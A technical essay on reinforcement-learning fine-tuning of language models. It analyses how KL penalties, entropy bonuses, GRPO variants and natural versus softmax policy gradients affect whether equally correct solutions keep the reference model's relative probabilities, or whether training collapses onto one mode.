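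The gap between the penalised optimum and this limit depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Averaged over the limit's outputs, the divergence is −ln *p*, which falls from 0.98 at β = 1 to 0.08 at β = 0.25 and approaches zero as β shrinks further. Dymetman believes this convergence result is new. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite at every positive β, because the penalised optimum always gives wrong outputs some probability and the limit gives them none. A standard language model also gives every text some probability, so developers cannot train one towards the limit by minimising this second divergence directly.

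### No penalty at all

At β = 0 the objective is the success rate, and every policy that is always correct scores 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the objective does not depend on how a policy spreads probability over correct solutions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* that the reference conditioned on success is still optimal. A policy that always writes B is also optimal.

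The optimum is unique at β = 0.000001 but not at β = 0. Comparing four policies that are never wrong shows how this happens.

| Policy | KL(policy, reference) | Score at β = 0.04 | Score at β = 0.001 | Score at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two thirds, B one third | 1.715 | 0.9314 | 0.99829 | 1 |
| A and B equally likely | 1.774 | 0.9291 | 0.99823 | 1 |
| Only A | 2.120 | 0.9152 | 0.99788 | 1 |
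| Only B | 2.813 | 0.8875 | 0.99719 | 1 |

The policies rank in the same order at every positive β, but the gaps between their scores shrink in proportion to β and vanish at β = 0. The two-to-one policy is optimal at every positive β, so it is also the limit of the optimal policies as β goes to zero. At β = 0 itself, it is only one of many optimal policies. Dymetman says of the policies that "Taking the limit before comparing destroys this information". The function −βx² behaves the same way, since its maximum is at x = 0 for every positive β, but at β = 0 every x gives the same value.

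The gaps are already small at the values of β developers use. At β = 0.001, the A-only policy scores about 0.0004 less than the two-to-one policy, a difference equal to one correct answer in roughly 2,500 attempts.

Small differences in success rate can easily outweigh that. Suppose an A-only policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time and a two-to-one policy 90 per cent. Their KL divergences from the reference are 1.83 and 1.24 respectively, so the A-only policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.085. If a network cannot represent the exact optimum, the best policy it can represent may therefore be more concentrated than that optimum when β is small.

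### Other objectives that depend only on the success rate

GRPO without the penalty does not quite maximise the success rate, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With a very large group, the mean reward is *p* and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The average update then follows

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof of the result, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, maximises *p* itself. For a finite group of size G, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives an extra factor of (G − 1)/G, which changes only the step size.

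Davis and Recht (2025) prove a more general result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. If an output's weight in the update depends only on whether it passed and how many of the other samples passed, the average update performs gradient ascent on some function of *p*, whatever the group size. Ordinary GRPO meets this condition, so its indifference does not require an infinitely large group.

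They also cover rejection sampling, which keeps a model's correct outputs and trains on them as examples. If the trainer keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct outputs, the method maximises log *p*. Another candidate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled outputs is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for one prompt.

The last two columns below give the slope of each function, meaning how much the objective gains per unit of extra success.

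| Objective | Function of p | Slope at p = 0.18 | Slope at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large group | 2 arcsin √p | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 2.0 | 0.0000008 |

The slopes determine which prompts have the most influence when training covers many. Pass@8 puts almost no weight on a prompt the policy already solves 90 per cent of the time, while GRPO puts more weight on it than on the harder one. But on a single prompt, all four functions rise with *p* to a maximum at *p* = 1. Davis and Recht point out that even over many prompts, the choice of function doesn't change the optimum if the policy is flexible enough to succeed on all of them.

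A policy that always writes A has a pass@8 of 1, the same as a policy that alternates between A and B, even though researchers often use pass@k to measure diversity. Training on pass@k can move effort towards hard prompts, but its optimum doesn't depend on whether the policy uses more than one solution to a prompt.

Adding the reference penalty to any of these objectives restores the two-to-one ratio. For a given success rate, the reward part is fixed, so the best policy is again the one with the smallest KL divergence. The optimal success rate, however, depends on the objective. Dymetman writes that GRPO optimises precisely the penalised expected reward, but this is strictly true only without the division by the standard deviation. With the division, the result for relative weights still holds, but the formula for the optimal success rate does not.

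### An entropy bonus leads to a different limit

Some developers replace the reference penalty with an entropy bonus. The two are closely related. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the penalty as

$$-\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where H is the entropy. The penalty thus contains an entropy bonus plus a second term that favours outputs the reference finds likely. Without the second term, every output starts on an equal footing, and the optimum for a bonus of strength τ is

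$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')/\tau}}$$

All correct outputs are equally likely under this policy, and so are all wrong ones. As τ approaches zero, the optimum becomes uniform over the correct set, so A and B each have probability one half. When τ is exactly zero, every fully correct policy is again optimal. The limit therefore depends on which term developers shrink. Shrinking the reference penalty leads to a two-to-one ratio between the probabilities of A and B, while shrinking the entropy bonus makes them equal.

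At any positive τ, wrong outputs keep some probability. In the three-output example with τ = 0.1, the wrong output has probability 1/(1 + 2e¹⁰), or about 1 in 44,000. Lochab, Li and Zhang state in their Theorem 5.2 that for small enough positive τ, the unique optimum is exactly uniform over correct outputs, with nothing on wrong ones. That is true only in the limit as τ goes to 0.

The mistake is in the first step of their proof. They take a policy with a small probability ε on wrong outputs, move that probability to a correct output, and assume that the entropy changes by at most a constant times ε. But the entropy changes by roughly ε log(1/ε), and log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

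If A and B each have probability one half and τ = 0.1, moving a probability of 0.00001 to the wrong output, half from each, lowers the expected reward by 0.00001. It also raises the entropy by about 0.000118, which adds about 0.0000118 to the objective after multiplying by τ. The gain is larger than the loss, so the uniform policy was not optimal. The paper's own training method does not depend on this theorem, because it applies a uniformity penalty only within the correct set.

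The error is tiny in a three-output example, but real prompts have far more wrong outputs than correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts any text that ends with the right eight tokens, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Wrong texts of a given length would outnumber correct ones by about 10⁴⁰ to one. Since 10⁴⁰ is about e⁹², the exact optimum would be wrong more than half the time for any τ above about 0.011. Lochab and colleagues warn that an entropy bonus over all outputs can raise the probability of wrong ones, and they found that its results were sensitive to the coefficient.

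Even the limit would be a poor policy in this case, because almost every text in the correct set is gibberish followed by the right answer, and a uniform distribution would give each one as much probability as a readable proof. A uniform distribution over solution modes makes more sense, but someone first has to decide which texts count as the same solution. The reference penalty avoids this problem by keeping the low probability that the reference gives to gibberish.

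### Other divergences keep the same weights

The reverse KL isn't special in preserving relative weights. An f-divergence is a general measure of the distance between two distributions, built from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

With f(u) = u log u it is the reverse KL, and with f(u) = −log u it is the forward KL. Let u(y) be the factor by which the policy changes output y's reference probability. For a smooth f, setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, with a constant λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives

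$$r(y) - \beta f'(u(y)) = \lambda$$

If f is strictly convex, f′ is always increasing, so each reward corresponds to exactly one value of u. A and B have the same reward, so they get the same multiplier. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting formula for the optimum, assuming that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, which keeps every output's probability positive. The two KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence satisfy this assumption.

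The result for relative weights requires only that f be strictly convex. The A-only policy with a success rate of 0.9 multiplies A's reference probability by 7.5 and B's by 0. The average multiplier, weighted by the reference, is 0.9/0.18 = 5. Using 5 for both gives A 0.60 and B 0.30, with the same success rate. Strict convexity means that replacing unequal multipliers with their weighted average always lowers the divergence, so the two-to-one policy scores higher. This argument also covers the plain chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², which fails Wu and colleagues' condition because its optimum can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero.

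Total variation is an exception because its function, ½|u − 1|, is made of straight lines and so isn't strictly convex. In the example, any fully correct policy that keeps A at 0.12 or more and B at 0.06 or more has a total variation of 0.82 from the reference. For β between 0 and 1, these policies are all optimal, including one with A at 0.94 and B at 0.06. Dropping B entirely would raise the distance to 0.88. The penalty therefore keeps B from falling below its original probability but does not fix the ratio of A to B.

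The choice of divergence also affects the success rate. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the optimum for a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy in the example gives A a probability of 0.645, B 0.322 and wrong outputs 0.033. The forward KL is mass-covering for wrong outputs too, so the error rate is 3.3 per cent, compared with 6 in 100 billion under the reverse KL. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* warns that either kind of penalty keeps the optimal success rate below 1. The shortfall under the reverse KL is negligible at commonly used values of β.

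This matters for GRPO because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, GRPO may apply the forward KL by accident. The optimiser differentiates GRPO's estimate of the reverse KL for the sampled outputs but ignores how changing the policy would change which outputs it samples. For samples drawn from the current policy, the resulting gradient is on average that of the forward KL. The ratio of A to B stays at two to one under either KL.

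### When correct answers earn different rewards

All of this assumes that correct outputs earn the same reward, but many recipes add bonuses for length or format. For two outputs with different rewards, the reverse KL optimum gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(B)}{\pi_\beta(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \frac{r(B) - r(A)}{\beta}$$

Suppose B is shorter and earns 1.05 instead of 1. Its odds against A rise by a factor of exp(0.05/β).

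| β | Increase in B's odds against A | B's share of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05-fold | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 1.2-fold | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 3.5-fold | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | e⁵⁰-fold, or about 5 × 10²¹ | almost 1 |
| 0 | no finite factor | 1 |

A tiny β and β = 0 now lead to practically the same policy, because the jump at zero occurs only when rewards are tied, and a bonus of 0.05 breaks the tie. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0007 is enough to make B as likely as A. The penalty therefore protects relative weights only against changes that earn no reward.

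GRPO can make small bonuses matter even more because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose every output in a group is correct, but half are A, with a reward of 1, and half are B, with a reward of 1.05. The standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B, the same as for wrong and right outputs in a group split evenly between them.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula for the odds to argue that the usual objective causes mode collapse, in which a policy settles on a few outputs. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They also simulated how β trades reward against likelihood under the reference. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75, and another group, less likely under the reference, had a reward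 of 1. By the formula, the policy should switch from the first group to the second when β falls below about 0.132. The trained policy switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

The paper's argument is convincing for unequal rewards. When rewards are equal, the optimum is concentrated only if the reference's distribution over correct outputs already was. The paper is right that lowering β doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, but it doesn't make it relatively less likely either. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong a description of training with tied rewards.

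In their language model experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They used several positive values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number, and most of those settled on 1, which the starting model was more likely to output. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain the runs that ended on 1 but not those that ended on 2, because with equal rewards the optimal policy never favors the answer that was less likely at the start.

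## Which optimum does training lead to?

Without the penalty, the objective gives every fully correct policy the same score, so the update rule determines which one training leads to. An exact natural policy gradient keeps A twice as likely as B and leads to the reference policy conditioned on success. The ordinary softmax policy gradient, which is closer to what GRPO computes, favours whichever correct answer was more likely at the start, and in the limit the policy produces only that answer. Sampling makes this drift partly random, and details of GRPO such as normalisation mostly affect how fast it happens.

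Gradient ascent alone guarantees very little about the mix of correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that exact gradient ascent in very small steps can never lower the share of outputs the checker accepts, but this doesn't determine which accepted outputs become more likely. The point also applies to A and B, although the paper is about wrong outputs that the checker accepts.

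### The natural policy gradient keeps the ratio

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, θ(y) for each output, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta(y')}}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the exact advantage is 1 − *p* for a correct output and −*p* for a wrong one. The natural policy gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to its output's advantage. Since subtracting *p* from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, the policy after training for a time *t* is

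$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{t\,r(y')}}$$

A and B get the same multiplier, so their ratio stays at two to one. As *t* grows, the wrong output's probability goes to zero and the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on success.

This is also the formula for the optimum under a reference penalty, with *t* in place of 1/β. Stopping an unpenalised run at time *t* therefore gives exactly the policy that is optimal for β = 1/*t*. At *t* = 4, the success rate is 92.3 per cent, the same as for the optimum at β = 0.25. The β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* corresponds to *t* = 25. This fits what Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models.

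*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves both results for any decision problem with finitely many states and actions. The natural gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. Müller and Cayci assume exact advantages, infinitely small steps and a policy that can set the probability of each action in each state independently.

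This result also holds when the model generates text token by token. The advantage of a token is the probability of eventual success after the token minus the probability before it. When these differences are added over a complete text, all but the first and last values cancel, leaving r(y) − *p*. The log-probability of each text therefore changes at the same rate as if the model had chosen the whole text at once.

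This update is hard to estimate from samples. It should raise the logits of a common correct answer and a rare one by the same amount, but a sampled group contains mostly common ones. To compensate, the trainer would have to divide each output's contribution by its probability, which GRPO doesn't do. This division would make the rare samples that do appear extremely influential.

### The softmax policy gradient favours the likelier answer

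Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the success rate. This introduces an extra factor of π(y):

$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - p\big)$$

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) writes both update rules as one formula in which this factor has an exponent of 0 for the natural gradient and 1 for the ordinary one. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives the change in their log-ratio:

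$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = (1-p)\,\big(\pi(A) - \pi(B)\big)$$

Whenever A is likelier than B, the ratio grows. To see how far it grows, multiply A's update by exp(−θ(A)). Because π(A) is exp(θ(A)) divided by the softmax total, the result is

$$e^{-\theta(A)}\,\frac{d\theta(A)}{dt} = \frac{1-p}{\sum_y e^{\theta(y)}}$$

The right-hand side is the same for B. The left-hand side is the rate at which exp(−θ(A)) falls, so exp(−θ(A)) and exp(−θ(B)) always fall at the same rate, and their difference stays constant.

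If each logit in the example starts as the logarithm of the reference probability, exp(−θ(A)) starts at 1/0.12, or 8.33, and exp(−θ(B)) starts at 1/0.06, or 16.67. Both fall by the same amount, so the second can fall only to 8.33 by the time the first reaches zero. This means B's weight in the softmax, exp(θ(B)), can at most double, from 0.06 to 0.12, while A's can grow without limit.

The sum of the three logits is also constant. Together, the two conserved quantities give the ratio *R* of A to B at any success rate:

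$$\frac{(R-1)^3(R+1)}{R^2} = 3.417\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.18, the solution is *R* = 2, as expected. The table compares the two update rules at higher success rates.

| Success rate | A and B, natural gradient | A and B, softmax gradient | Ratio, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.120 and 0.060 | 0.120 and 0.060 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.600 and 0.300 | 0.782 and 0.118 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 0.660 and 0.330 | 0.942 and 0.048 | 19.4 |
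| 99.9% | 0.666 and 0.333 | 0.982 and 0.017 | 59.4 |

Under the softmax gradient, B is about twice as likely at 90 per cent success as it was at the start, but by 99 per cent it is less likely than under the reference. B loses probability even though it is always correct, because A's logit rises faster. The collapse is slow because, late in training, the ratio grows with the square root of training time, so doubling it requires training for four times as long.

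These ratios depend heavily on there being only one wrong output. If the 0.82 were spread over very many wrong outputs, each wrong logit would get a tiny gradient and hardly move. The success rate would then rise almost entirely because the correct logits rose, and A would be about 62 times as likely as B at 90 per cent success and about 677 times as likely at 99 per cent.

The result also depends on whether A and B are single texts or solution modes. Suppose A is a mode with twice as many texts as B, and all the texts are equally likely. In a softmax over whole texts, no text starts with a higher probability than another, so the ratio of A to B stays at two to one. A language model, however, chooses one token at a time. If a single early token determines whether it factors or completes the square, and both modes are equally likely to succeed, the logits for that token follow the same equation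 as before, with A and B now standing for modes. If completing the square succeeds more often, its higher advantage can outweigh its lower starting probability.

A real network also doesn't have separate logits for each prompt. Its weights are shared, so an update that makes A more likely may also make B more likely, particularly if the two solutions share steps. The worked ratios show the direction and possible strength of one effect, but they are not predictions for a language model.

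### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the law for the log-ratio for arbitrary rewards. If *a* is an outcome's advantage, their theorem is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} = \pi(i)\,a(i) - \pi(j)\,a(j)$$

They assume one logit per outcome and exact gradient ascent in infinitely small steps. From this they conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to collapse, even among equally rewarded outcomes.

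The theorem is correct, but the paper's abstract overstates it by describing collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm. The natural policy gradient maximises the same objective and keeps the ratio constant. The abstract also describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in rewards, but that is how it changes under the natural gradient, and it implies no drift between equally rewarded outcomes.

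Sinha and colleagues also argue that one outcome's probability grows exponentially relative to the others. The growth is not exponential when rewards are 1 and 0, because the advantage of a correct output shrinks as the failure rate falls. In the three-output example, the ratio grows with the square root of time, and with very many wrong outputs it grows in proportion to time.

They illustrate the mechanism with an agent that moves across a grid towards one of two equally rewarded destinations. There are 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. The agent found both early in training, but after training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, it almost always went to the destination with 35 routes. A softmax over whole routes, all equally likely at the start, would have kept choosing that destination five times as often as the other. But the agent chooses one step at a time, and many routes share their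 early steps, so success on one route makes others to the same destination more likely. A language model's solutions similarly share early tokens.

Two analyses disagree about whether GRPO collapses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) groups outputs into recurring modes and finds that the correct mode with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds that GRPO preserves the initial relative probabilities of correct solutions, apart from sampling noise.

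The two papers disagree because their equations assume different update rules. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model training with the natural gradient, while Rad and colleagues use the ordinary gradient on softmax logits. GRPO computes an ordinary gradient with respect to the network's weights, so Rad and colleagues' model is closer to practice. It still leaves out the shared weights and the optimiser, such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight.

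How training is modelled also affects comparisons between algorithms. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a winner-takes-all collapse for STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct outputs, because they give each correct output a score that rises with its frequency. GRPO also samples outputs in proportion to their probability and reinforces the correct ones, but they give its correct outputs a score that doesn't depend on frequency. The difference they predict between the two methods therefore seems to come more from how they modelled the methods than from the methods themselves.

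### What sampling adds

In practice, GRPO sees only a small group of outputs. For a softmax with one logit per output, the advantages in a group sum to zero, which makes its update very simple. If output *y* appears *N* times in a group of *G*, its logit changes by

$$\Delta\theta(y) = \eta\,\frac{N}{G}\,a(y)$$

where η is the step size. An output that doesn't appear gets no change to its logit, and its probability falls if the others' logits rise enough. A group with two As and no Bs therefore raises the ratio of A to B, while a group with one of each leaves it alone. On average A appears more often, so the expected update pushes the ratio in the same direction as the exact gradient.

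Small groups make the actual training path noisy. At the reference model's probabilities, B is missing from 37 per cent of groups of 16 samples, the size used in *DeepSeek-R1*, and from 2 per cent of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. A correct solution with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 98 per cent of groups of 16.

Lochab and colleagues build a theory of collapse from this. They prove that, for two correct solutions, the expected change in the log-ratio at each step is

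$$\eta\,a^{+} K\,\big(\pi(A) - \pi(B)\big)$$

where *K* is the group size and *a*⁺ is the advantage of a correct output. They treat solutions with the same reasoning strategy as a single output, with one logit each. As the gap between A and B widens, they argue, the collapse speeds up.

This is right early in training but not later, because *a*⁺ shrinks as the success rate rises. In the three-output example with exact advantages, the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.049 at the start, 0.066 at 90 per cent success and only 0.009 at 99 per cent. A policy can therefore become nearly perfect and stop learning while B still has some probability.

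They also argue that a solution cannot recover once its probability is far below 1/*K*, because the policy almost never samples it. Strictly, recovery remains possible because a softmax never gives an output zero probability. But the solution takes longer to be sampled as its probability falls, and by the time it is, most groups may contain only correct answers and have no effect on training.

Lochab and colleagues tested the theory on a softmax over 20 tokens, three of them correct. They trained it using GRPO without a reference penalty for 300 steps, with five random seeds for each of three starting points. The last column gives the entropy of the final distribution over the three correct tokens, where 100 per cent means all three are equally likely. A dash means they reported no figure.

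| Starting weights of the correct tokens | Token that dominated | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The first in all five runs | 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The first in all five runs | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | — |

The case where the three tokens start equally likely is the most informative. Exact gradient ascent would keep them equally likely, but any difference between them would grow. A group of samples nearly always contains unequal numbers of each token, so chance creates the first difference and later updates amplify it. The experiment confirms that this happens when each answer has its own logit, but it cannot show how strong the effect is in a network with billions of shared weights.

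Even with a natural gradient, chance can change the ratio between correct solutions. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add sampling noise to their model, with a size inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Nothing pulls the ratio back after a random change, so it drifts like the frequency of a neutral gene in a small population. Their model keeps this noise even when every output is correct. In GRPO, however, a group of only correct answers has zero advantages, so the drift slows as the success rate approaches 1 and may stop before any solution has taken over.

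### How clipping and normalisation change the drift

In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every logit change for a prompt by the same number, 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on that prompt. The division therefore doesn't change the ratio of A to B at a given success rate, and A is still 6.6 times as likely as B at 90 per cent. It does change how fast the policy reaches that success rate. The multiplier rises from 3.3 at 90 per cent success to 10 at 99 per cent, so GRPO keeps updating the policy on prompts that it has almost solved.

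This makes a large difference in long runs. Rad and colleagues show that, with the division and a perfect checker, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t². In the three-output example without the division, it falls only as 1/t. Late in a run, the ratio of A to B therefore grows in proportion to training time with the division, but only in proportion to the square root of training time without it.

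Finite groups weaken this effect. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a prompt with a success rate of 5 or 95 per cent, groups of 8 produce on average 54 per cent of the update that very large groups would. As the success rate approaches 1, the boost from the division levels off at √(G − 1), where G is the group size. For groups of 16, this limit is about 3.9.

**Skipping unanimous groups.** Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong have no effect on the policy, so leaving them out does not change the ratio. But DAPO also samples more prompts to replace them. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of 8 would be unanimous. At that rate, replacing them gives a batch about 1.8 times as many mixed groups as it would have unfiltered. Each step then moves the policy further, raising both the success rate and the ratio.

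Clipping matters only when the trainer reuses samples for several updates, and it can then slow the drift. Suppose a single token decides between A and B. A's probability grows faster early in training, so it reaches the limit of 1.2 times its old value first, and B's probability can then catch up. If both reach the limit, they have grown by the same factor, as they would under the natural gradient.

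Later the upper limit can favour A. Once A's probability exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83, it cannot grow by another 20 per cent, so the limit never applies to it. The limit can still apply to B, since a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its samples stop pushing it up.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. The rare token can then reach 0.0128 in one round, which makes it easier for B to recover. But early in training, the higher limit can also help A pull ahead. Its effect on the ratio depends on which of these happens more often. The higher limit cannot create an update for a solution that the policy never samples.

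The token-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises for length by dividing each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a short response has more influence than one in a long response. If a single early token decides between A and B, training pushes towards each roughly in proportion to its probability divided by its length.

Suppose A takes 600 tokens and B takes 200. The push towards A is 0.12/600, or 0.0002, and the push towards B is 0.06/200, or 0.0003, so B gains on A despite being half as likely. With this normalisation, training may converge on the shorter solution instead of the likelier one. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight.

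### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to contradict this. It claims that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples is biased toward those closest to the original model in KL divergence. The closest fully correct policy is the original model conditioned on success, which keeps A twice as likely as B.

Their theorem treats training as two alternating steps. The first removes the current policy's wrong outputs to get a target distribution. The second finds the policy that minimizes KL(target, policy) among those the model can represent. If every step is exact, the process converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting policy.

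In the example, the first target gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third, and a policy that can represent any distribution needs only one round to reach it. But policy gradient takes only a small step towards each target, which changes the ratio of A to B. A's probability is 0.547 below its target and B's is 0.273 below, so A's logit rises twice as far as B's. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.06.

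If the target stayed fixed, further small steps would eventually restore the ratio to two to one. But training on the policy's own samples replaces the target after every step, and the next target also has a ratio of 2.06. The drift therefore builds up until the softmax gradient ends up at A alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues state that the process reaches the same limit with inexact steps as long as the errors have a finite sum, but this isn't true. Suppose the first step produces a policy that gives A and B one half each, instead of two thirds and one third. The error, measured in KL divergence, is 0.057. That policy is already fully correct, so it is its own target, and every later step can be exact. The errors then sum to 0.057, but the ratio of A to B stays at one to one instead of two to one.

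Two of their other assumptions also conflict if any wrong output exists. They require every policy to give every output nonzero probability, but also require at least one of those policies to be always correct. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about limits. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet their geometric conditions and that this may prevent exact convergence.

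Their experiments support the weaker claim that, at similar performance on a new task, models trained by reinforcement learning keep more of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. They tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used no reference penalty.

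To find out why, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two trained the model on its own samples (on-policy), and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The models trained on their own samples stayed closer to the original model and forgot less, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. This is good evidence that on-policy sampling causes the difference.

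Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small task in which they could calculate the closest fully correct distribution. They first trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many distributions were fully correct. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

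Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels, but supervised training on labels drawn from the closest distribution caused even less. If reinforcement learning had reached the closest solution, there would have been little room for this improvement. The result suggests that reinforcement learning gets closer than ordinary supervised training but doesn't reach the minimum.

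The three-output example shows that a policy can stay close to the reference and still lose the reference's relative weights. All three policies below have a success rate of 90 per cent. The last comes from supervised training in which every correct example happened to be B.

| Policy | A | B | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
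| Softmax policy gradient | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| Supervised training on B | 0 | 0.90 | 2.23 | infinite |

The softmax policy is much closer to the reference than the supervised one by either measure, even though its ratio of A to B has more than tripled. The measure in the last column best predicted forgetting in the digit task, explaining 96 per cent of the variance, and it differs by only 0.02 between the first two policies. A model could therefore forget very little of its earlier abilities and still concentrate heavily on one of its correct solutions.

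## Do trained models keep the reference's relative weights?

Trained models mostly don't keep the reference's relative weights, at least in the experiments that come closest to testing this. Small models trained without the KL penalty usually end up using fewer correct solutions than they started with, even when their accuracy rises. It is less clear whether they end up favoring the solution the reference preferred, because most studies measure how concentrated the correct answers are, not which ones become more likely. A better-known finding is that trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get hundreds of attempts, but this doesn't show how probability is divided among correct answers.

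### What would answer the question

Take two correct solutions to the same prompt, *i* and *j*, and plot the trained model's log-ratio against the reference's. A line through many such pairs has a slope *s*:

$$\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} \approx s\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)}$$

A slope of 1 means that training preserved the relative weights on average, and a slope above 1 means that it exaggerated the differences between them. A slope of 0 means that training evened out the weights if the points lie close to the line. If the points are widely scattered, it means that one solution came to dominate on each prompt, regardless of which one the reference preferred.

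The table applies this to the running example, where the reference writes A twice as often as B.

| Trained ratio of A to B | Slope | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 8 to 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 8 | −3 | 0.20 |

An exact natural policy gradient would give a slope of 1. The softmax policy gradient, which made A 6.6 times as likely as B at 90 per cent success, would give 2.7. The last column is easier to measure than the slope, and several studies use something like it. If it falls, training has not preserved the weights, but its value is the same whether A or B ended up more likely.

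The test needs solutions that earn the same reward, a run at β = 0, and good estimates of each solution's probability under both the reference and the trained model. Sampling error in the reference's probabilities biases the slope towards zero. Leaving out solutions that the trained model never produces discards the cases where sharpening is strongest.

The 20-token experiment by Lochab and colleagues, which had no reference penalty, allows a rough version of the test. If training multiplied every log-ratio by the same number (the slope), the entropies they report imply a slope of about 4.6 for starting weights of 4 : 2 : 1 and about 11 for 1.5 : 1.2 : 1. Both are far above 1, the slope that would preserve the relative weights. They also differ, so a single slope may describe the change poorly.

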